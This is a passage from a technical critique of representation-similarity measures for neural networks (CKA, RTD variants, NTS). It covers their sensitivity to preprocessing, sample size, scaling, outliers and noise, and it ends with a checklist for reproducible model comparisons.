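A wider range doesn't by itself make a score more informative. Raising every CKA score to the tenth power turns 0.80 into 0.11 and 0.95 into 0.60 but keeps the pairs in the same order. A better test would count how often a pair of models from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families. The 17 models form 136 pairs, enough to calculate this for both measures, but Wang and Hu show only the maps.

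Wang and Hu chose layer 6 because it separated the models best. Using that layer to illustrate how well a measure separates models will tend to overstate the result. Choosing the layer on ToxiGen and reporting the scores on TruthfulQA would have avoided this. They include maps for layer 12, layer 18 and the second-to-last layer in an appendix, so readers can check whether the pattern holds at other layers.

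### Did CKA get the same preprocessing?

Wang and Hu standardised (z-scored) each neuron's activations before computing NTS, a step they call crucial, but they do not mention doing so for CKA. If they computed CKA on the raw activations, differences between the NTS and CKA results could come from the inputs as well as the measures.

Linear CKA is even more sensitive to neurons with large activations than distances are. If a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal standard deviations, except for one whose standard deviation is eight times as large, that neuron contributes 8² = 64 times as much to squared distances as any other. This is still only about 1.5 per cent of the total. CKA's denominator uses the squared entries of XᵀX, which grow with the fourth power of the standard deviation. There, the large neuron contributes 8⁴ = 4,096 times as much as any other, slightly more than the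 remaining 4,095 together.

Suppose two models each have one neuron with sixteen times the usual standard deviation. These two neurons respond to the inputs in the same way, but nothing else in the models is related. With many inputs, CKA is about 0.94, but after z-scoring it is close to 0. A few large neurons could make unrelated models look alike, which might explain some of the scores above 0.8. They could also make related models look different if training changed just those neurons.

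The standard CKA score is biased upward when inputs are few, so z-scoring alone would not make the comparison fair. For two unrelated layers whose activations vary equally in d directions, the expected score with n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for 100 directions and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations usually vary mostly along relatively few directions, so the bias may be modest on raw data, but z-scoring tends to spread the variation over more directions and can make the bias worse. A fair comparison would therefore use NTS and a bias-corrected CKA, each with and without z-scoring.

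### A distilled model and its parent

The measures disagree most strikingly on the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on outputs from R1 (distillation). Wang and Hu found that CKA between the distilled model and the Qwen2.5 family was surprisingly low, while NTS-E was high. They conclude that distillation changed the geometry of the representations but left a "topological backbone" in place.

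Their own SRTD-lite scores suggest the opposite. On TruthfulQA questions at layer 6, the distilled model is further from its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (a score of 80), than InternLM2.5 is from Mistral (47), although those two come from different families. Wang and Hu attribute the unreliability of such scores to a few very long bars, but here the three longest bars add up to only 1.76 of the 80, about 2 per cent, and 0.69 of the 47. Removing all six would leave scores of about 78 and 46.

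SRTD-lite depends on how far the merge thresholds moved, while NTS depends only on their order, so the disagreement is not simply between topology and geometry. Distillation may have changed many distances but largely preserved which inputs merge first. Alternatively, z-scoring may have removed the change before Wang and Hu computed NTS. Computing CKA on z-scored activations, or NTS on raw ones, for this pair would help to separate these explanations.

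A model's ancestry doesn't show how similar it still is to its parent. Distillation on long reasoning texts could change the sixth layer substantially, and a low CKA would then be accurate. A score that ignores such changes is useful for identifying where a model came from, and NTS did better in this one case, but such a score is a poor measure of how much training changed a model.

### What fine-tuning for chat changes

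Tulchinskii and colleagues used RTD-lite to compare LLaMA2-7B with its chat-tuned version on 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 dialogues. At each of the 32 layers, they averaged the scores for texts and dialogues separately. The gap between the two averages was small and stable up to layer 15, then grew in the upper layers and exceeded two standard deviations from layer 24 on.

They take this result and their comparison of attention maps as evidence that fine-tuning significantly changes only the weights of later layers. The gap between texts and dialogues is weak evidence for this. If fine-tuning affected both kinds of passage equally, the gap could be small in the lower layers even if both scores were high there. The texts also averaged 320 tokens and the dialogues 181, so the texts would tend to score higher regardless of content.

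A layer's activations also depend on every layer below it, so a small change to the weights of layer 5 can produce a large difference at layer 25. To locate the changes, one could copy the chat model's weights into the base model one layer at a time and measure the effect. Tulchinskii and colleagues report no CKA scores for their experiment, so it doesn't show whether the measures agree.

### Training with one measure and scoring with another

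If we train an autoencoder to lower its RTD, we can check whether a measure of geometry improves too. Wang and Hu did this with the autoencoders they had trained on topological losses to compress each image to 16 numbers. They calculated the linear correlation between the pairwise distances before and after compression, which is close to what RSA measures. The table gives their results for COIL-20, a set of 1,440 pictures of 20 objects, and for Fashion-MNIST.

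| Divergence in the loss | Distance correlation, COIL-20 | RTD, COIL-20 | Distance correlation, Fashion-MNIST | RTD, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 6.13 | 0.874 | 6.43 |
| RTD | 0.942 | 1.28 | 0.954 | 1.28 |
| SRTD | 0.948 | 1.21 | 0.957 | 1.29 |
| RTD-lite | 0.904 | 0.99 | 0.937 | 1.38 |
| SRTD-lite | 0.930 | 1.00 | 0.941 | 1.42 |

Every topological loss greatly reduced RTD and improved the distance correlation. Some of this agreement follows from the method, because lowering RTD moves some of the distances towards their original values.

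On COIL-20, RTD and distance correlation no longer agree when only the four networks trained with a topological loss are compared. The network trained with RTD-lite has the best RTD but the lowest distance correlation. The differences in RTD are smaller than their reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.4, so the order could easily change in another run. On Fashion-MNIST, the networks trained with RTD and SRTD do best on both scores.

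The two kinds of score can also improve by very different amounts. Tulchinskii and colleagues compressed a synthetic dataset of eleven spheres in 101 dimensions, with one sphere enclosing the other ten, into a plane. Adding RTD to the loss raised the distance correlation from 0.311 to 0.626, but RTD fell by only 3 per cent, from 41.0 to 39.6, which is within the reported uncertainty. A plane cannot reproduce high-dimensional spheres nested inside another, so most of the topological difference remains however the model is trained, but the broad arrangement of the points can still improve.

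## What can distort a topological score?

The RTD score for the same pair of networks can change with the number of inputs, the scaling of distances and the choice of distance measure. One unusual input, or noise spread over thousands of neurons, can also make the score large. CKA has comparable faults.

### The number of inputs

RTD and its variants add up the lengths of bars, and more inputs usually produce more bars. How fast the total grows depends on the data. If n inputs are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so the length of the spanning tree grows in proportion to n^(1−1/d). Doubling the number of inputs multiplies the length by 1.41 in two dimensions and by 1.87 in ten. RTD-lite is a difference between two tree lengths, and it grows at a similar rate if the networks differ in how they arrange close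 neighbours. If they differ only in the gaps between a few large clusters, it hardly grows.

We therefore can't convert a score for 100 inputs into a score for 500 by multiplying it by a fixed factor. Barannikov and colleagues used batches of 100 words for their language models and 500 images for their classifiers, so we can't compare the two sets of scores, even though they come from the same paper.

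Averaging over several random draws reduces only the random error. For the word embeddings, the standard deviation of RTD over ten batches was 8 per cent of its value on average. If this is the spread between single batches, the mean of ten has a standard error of about 2.5 per cent. But that mean still estimates the score for 100 words, and averaging a thousand batches would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the score for all 10,000 words.

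Measures that depend on close neighbours probably need more inputs than measures of broad layout. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested this for CKA on ImageNet-1k. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which gives weight mainly to close neighbours, still varied slightly more than that with 30,000. Most edges of a spanning tree are short, so scores based on one may also depend mainly on close neighbours. RTD uses 500 inputs by default. The simplest check is to repeat the comparison with half and twice as many inputs and see whether the pairs of networks keep the same order of similarity.

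### The 0.9 quantile

RTD divides each distance matrix by its 0.9 quantile. A single outlier hardly affects this quantile, but a small group of outliers can change it a lot.

Suppose a network places most inputs within a distance of 2 of one another and a few in a tight group about 100 away. In a sample of 500 with 26 far inputs, 9.9 per cent of the pairs link the far group to the rest, and the 0.9 quantile of the distances is at most 2. With 27 far inputs, the share is 10.2 per cent and the quantile jumps to about 100, so scaling makes distances among the other 473 inputs about fifty times smaller than before. If both networks have this far group, differences in how they arrange the other inputs then barely affect the score. If about 5.3 per cent of the whole dataset lies in the far group, roughly half of random samples will have the larger quantile, so an average over ten samples mixes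 scores on two different scales.

Ordinary classifiers have a milder form of the problem. With ten equally common classes, about 90 per cent of pairs contain inputs from different classes, so the quantile measures the distance between classes. Suppose 500 inputs form ten classes of 50, neighbours within a class are 1 apart, and inputs from different classes are 5 apart. During training, the distance between classes grows to 15 and nothing else changes.

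| Distances | RTD-lite, early compared with late | RTD-lite, late compared with early | Source of the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 90 | 9 gaps between classes |
| Divided by the 0.9 quantile | 65 | 0 | 490 edges within classes |

On raw distances, the bars correctly show that the classes moved apart. After scaling, the gaps between classes are the same in both networks, and the score comes entirely from classes that now look tighter. The larger direction has also switched. (NTS is 1 in both cases because the order of the merges did not change.)

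Dividing by the median would remove the jump caused by one small, distant group, but not the effect of ten classes, since most pairs would still lie in different classes. Any such rule is a convention, and readers can see how much the result depends on it if a paper reports both quantiles, both tree lengths and a score on raw distances.

### Which distance?

RTD accepts any symmetric matrix of distances, so researchers also have to choose between Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors and so ignores their lengths. For inputs a, b and c at (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), a joins c first under Euclidean distance, at 1.41, but joins b first under cosine distance, at 0. The better choice depends on what the network or its users do with the layer's activations. If a search engine ranks images by the angle between their activation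 vectors, for example, that is a reason to use cosine distance.

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. Euclidean and cosine distance therefore rank all pairs in the same order, so NTS is the same for either. RTD can differ because squaring changes the relative lengths of the bars.

Neurons with very large activations can distort both Euclidean and cosine distances. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one neuron needs about 64 times the standard deviation of a typical neuron to contribute as much to squared Euclidean distances as all the others combined, compared with eight times for CKA. A neuron that large also dominates the angles between vectors. A neuron with a large *constant* value has no effect on Euclidean distance, but it makes all the vectors point in almost the same direction. Cosine distance then becomes nearly proportional to the squared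 Euclidean distance between the remaining activations, so it no longer ignores their lengths. Subtracting each neuron's mean first prevents this.

Z-scoring also evens out the variances, but it enlarges neurons that hardly vary, and their small variations may be noise.

### A few very long bars

At layer 6 of Wang and Hu's StereoSet comparison, a single dominant bar appeared in both RTD-lite and SRTD-lite. Such a bar can arise when one network places an input far from all the others and the second network places it at a typical distance. The input then joins the rest very late in the first network, and the delay becomes one long bar. Scaling doesn't shorten the bar, because a single input belongs to only 0.2 per cent of the pairs and so barely changes the quantile used for scaling.

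For one bar to outweigh all the others combined, the input would have to be extremely far away. In the TruthfulQA comparison of DeepSeek's distilled model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SRTD-lite is 80, an average of 0.08 for each of the 999 bars. A single bar would therefore have to be about 80 long, or 80 times the 0.9 quantile, to outweigh the rest. If the ordinary StereoSet bars are of similar size, an input with abnormally large activations is a more likely cause of such a long bar than a disagreement about what the input means.

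When no bar dominates, the longest bars are the method's most useful output. On TruthfulQA, the longest bar for the distilled model and its parent joins the two questions about marriage law. The table lists the next two longest bars for this pair, and then the three longest for InternLM2.5 and Mistral.

| Models | Bar length | The two questions | The two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.593 | who rings the bells of Notre Dame; whom Leonardo DiCaprio is dating | "I have no comment" to both |
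| Same | 0.560 | what makes our planet unique; how our solar system is unique | both deny it in almost the same words |
| InternLM2.5 and Mistral | 0.277 | what the best medicine is; which learning algorithm always works best | time; deep learning |
| Same | 0.212 | whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize; whether some developed countries eat much more beef per person than the US | "Yes" to both |
| Same | 0.196 | whether to wash chicken before cooking; whether coughing can stop a heart attack | both say yes and recommend it |

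In most of these pairs, different questions have the same or a very similar answer. Wang and Hu recorded only the last token's activation, so one model may group these entries mainly by how the answer ends while the other keeps more information about the question. We could test this by giving both models many unrelated questions with identical answers and comparing the distances. Wang and Hu note that such local shifts also occur between models of the same family, so a long bar is not evidence that two models have different origins.

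Researchers can guard against a dominant bar by reporting the share of the total that comes from the longest few bars and recomputing the score without the inputs that produce those bars. They should fix the rule for removing inputs before they see the results.

### Noise in many dimensions

A layer can have thousands of neurons even if the structure of interest, such as a ring of orientations, needs only two dimensions. The other dimensions may contain variation unrelated to the ring. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) show how such variation hides loops in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*.

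In one published example, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 is added to every coordinate of a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions. The noise alone puts two points about √(2 · 50 · 0.25²) = 2.5 apart. Two neighbours on the circle are therefore about 2.5 apart instead of nearly 0, and two opposite points are about √(4 + 6.25) = 3.2 apart instead of 2. Random variation changes each of these distances by about 0.25. The loop forms late and soon fills in, so it looks much like the many short-lived loops that noise creates.

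Damrich and colleagues tested 13 distances on 1,000 points from each of five shapes, including a circle, a sphere and a torus. For a shape with one loop, their score was the gap between the longest and second-longest loop bars, divided by the longest. For the circle in 50 dimensions, the score for Euclidean distance fell to zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With the noise fixed at 0.25, no clear loop remained above about 30 dimensions.

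Two distances based on random walks did much better. Both start from a graph that joins each point to its nearest neighbours.

- *Effective resistance* measures how many steps a random walker needs on average to get from point i to point j and back, divided by the total number of edge ends in the graph. A correction removes terms that depend only on how many neighbours i and j have, because in large graphs these terms otherwise swamp the rest.
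- *Diffusion distance* starts one walker at i and another at j and compares where each is likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

Both distances work because nearest neighbours still carry information about the shape when the distances between points have become similar. Shortest paths on the same graph helped only a little, because a single stray edge across the circle shortens many of them. The same edge hardly affects a random walk, which can take many other edges.

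The random-walk distances again scored highest on six single-cell gene-activity datasets with known cycles. On the torus, however, effective resistance only matched Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly, until the team sampled more points. The team also reports each method at its best settings for each dataset, which nobody could choose without knowing the right answer. Some long-lasting loops in the gene data were probably wrong, so the team recommends looking at the points that form a loop before interpreting it.

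These experiments concern loops and voids in one point cloud at a time, and the team mentions network activations only as a possible application. But RTD's loop bars should have the same weakness. If two networks contain the same ring plus unrelated variation, the union takes the smaller of two noisy distances for every pair of inputs, so it connects inputs earlier than either network does. RTD is then positive even though the ring is the same. One could compute effective resistance separately in each network and run RTD on the two resulting matrices. We would want to see this version recover a known ring from two noisy copies before trusting it on real layers.

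### CKA has its own faults

A single input can also ruin a CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a representation with a copy in which one input has moved a distance c away. As c grows, linear CKA approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / mean of ‖xᵢ‖²) · √D,

where x is the moved input's original activation vector after centring, the mean runs over all n inputs, and D is the *participation ratio*, an estimate of how many dimensions the cloud effectively fills. For 10,000 inputs, a moved input of average squared length and D = 25, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, although 9,999 inputs are exactly where they were. In the limit, the copy's similarity matrix records only the difference between that input and all the others.

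Moving a whole class has a similar effect. Davari and colleagues show that shifting one of two linearly separable classes can lower CKA even though the same boundary still separates them with the same margin. This shift also affects RTD. If half the inputs move far away, the 0.9 quantile grows with the gap, so scaling shrinks all distances within the classes. NTS should change little, since the merges inside each class keep their order. Davari and colleagues also optimised networks to have a high or low CKA with little change in their behaviour. RTD can serve as a training loss, so it could probably be manipulated in the same way.

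*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tests how outliers affect similarity scores, using 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and 10,000 CIFAR-10 representations from a vision transformer. In both cases, a large enough change to 2 per cent of the points drove CKA and two neighbour-based measures almost to zero. Scores from measures that use only the order of distances stayed high, and the most they can fall depends only on the share of outliers.

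Surprisingly, the scores of neighbour-based measures collapsed even though 98 per cent of the points had not moved, possibly because these measures rank neighbours by dot product. A very long vector has a large dot product with many other vectors and can displace the true neighbours from their neighbour lists. With Euclidean distance, a far outlier drops off those lists instead.

CKA is also biased upward when there are few inputs, because linear CKA's numerator includes each input's similarity with itself. If two layers are unrelated, the products for different inputs tend to cancel, but the product for an input with itself is always positive. With few inputs and many dimensions, these self-comparisons make up most of the sum. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* recommends a debiased version that leaves them out and ranges from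 −1 to 1. An outlier can still dominate the remaining terms, so it is still necessary to check for outliers when using the debiased score.

### What score would chance give?

A *permutation baseline* shows how similar two representations would look if their inputs did not correspond. We keep the first matrix fixed, shuffle the rows of the second, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. Shuffling changes only the pairing of inputs, so each point cloud keeps its shape, scale, width and outliers. With 999 shuffles, we get the p-value by counting the shuffles that make the representations look at least as similar as the real pairing does, adding 1, and dividing by 1,000.

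If a layer places four inputs at 0, 1, 5 and 6, we can list all 24 ways to shuffle them. RTD-lite on raw distances is 0 for the 8 shuffles that keep the same inputs paired and 3 for the other 16, so its mean is 2. Even two identical networks would have a p-value of 8/24, or one third, so four inputs are too few to establish any similarity.

The baseline can also give RTD a fixed zero point. The quantity

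1 − RTD / (mean RTD after shuffling)

is 1 for identical representations and 0 at chance level. The relabelled network, which places the same inputs at 0, 5, 1 and 6, scores 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 when we use RTD-lite. Because a larger sample raises both numbers in the fraction, this ratio should depend less on sample size than RTD itself, although not necessarily by the same amount for every network. Barannikov and colleagues report no such baseline.

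*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) converts each raw similarity score into an effect size, with a zero point taken from shuffled data, and reports a p-value with it. This is meant to correct for the width and depth of the models being compared. Depth matters if researchers report the best match between any two layers, because two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers that could produce a high score. Researchers must then repeat the whole search for the best match after every shuffle to compute the baseline.

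Any two trained classifiers group images by class, so they easily score as more similar than they would if the inputs were randomly shuffled. If the labels are known, we can shuffle inputs only within each class, which tests whether the networks agree on anything beyond the classes. Neither kind of shuffle changes a barcode distance.

### What score would another training run give?

A second baseline is how much copies of the same network differ when trained with different random seeds. If models A and B differ no more than two such copies of A do, their score is no evidence that the difference between them matters.

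The RTD paper's ensemble experiment contains a baseline of this type. Four ResNet-20 networks trained from different random starts had an average RTD of 15.27, measured on batches of 500 test images. An ensemble built with a method known to give less varied networks had an average of 10.45. An RTD of 10 between two ResNet-20 networks on these data would therefore be less than the usual difference between training runs, but a reader could not tell this from the number alone.

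A baseline from one training set may not apply to another. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained copies of the same network on independent noisy datasets and measured how well neighbours in one predicted neighbours in the other. For a simple linear network, they derive the correlation ρ between two copies from the signal-to-noise ratio S and from α, the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

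- ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,
- ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With S = 10, ρ is 0.42 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 as α approaches 1, and is 0.91 at α = 2. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real data, near the point where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training set. Adding training data can make copies less alike, and better accuracy on new data doesn't guarantee closer agreement. They didn't use RTD or CKA, but their result is a good reason to train the copies with the same amount of data and label noise as the models being compared.

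Variation between random batches of inputs doesn't measure variation between training runs. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each network belongs to nine of them, so error bars should come from resampling networks, not pairs.

### A comparison that others can repeat

1. Publish the list of inputs, the checkpoints, the layers and the way each activation vector was extracted.
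2. Choose the distance and the preprocessing before computing any scores. Repeat the main result with and without z-scoring.
3. Use one sample size and at least ten random draws, with the same draws for every pair of networks and every measure. Repeat with half and twice as many inputs.
4. Report the 0.9 quantile and the tree length of each distance matrix, and give RTD-lite on raw as well as scaled distances.
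5. Compute NTS and debiased CKA on the same activations.
6. Report the share of the total that comes from the longest bars and list the inputs behind them. Recompute all the scores without those inputs.
7. Shuffle the pairing of inputs 999 times, both freely and within classes. RTD-lite is fast enough for this. If the result is the best of several layers, repeat the choice of layer in each shuffle.
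8. Train at least five copies of each model where possible, and compare the difference between models with the difference between copies.
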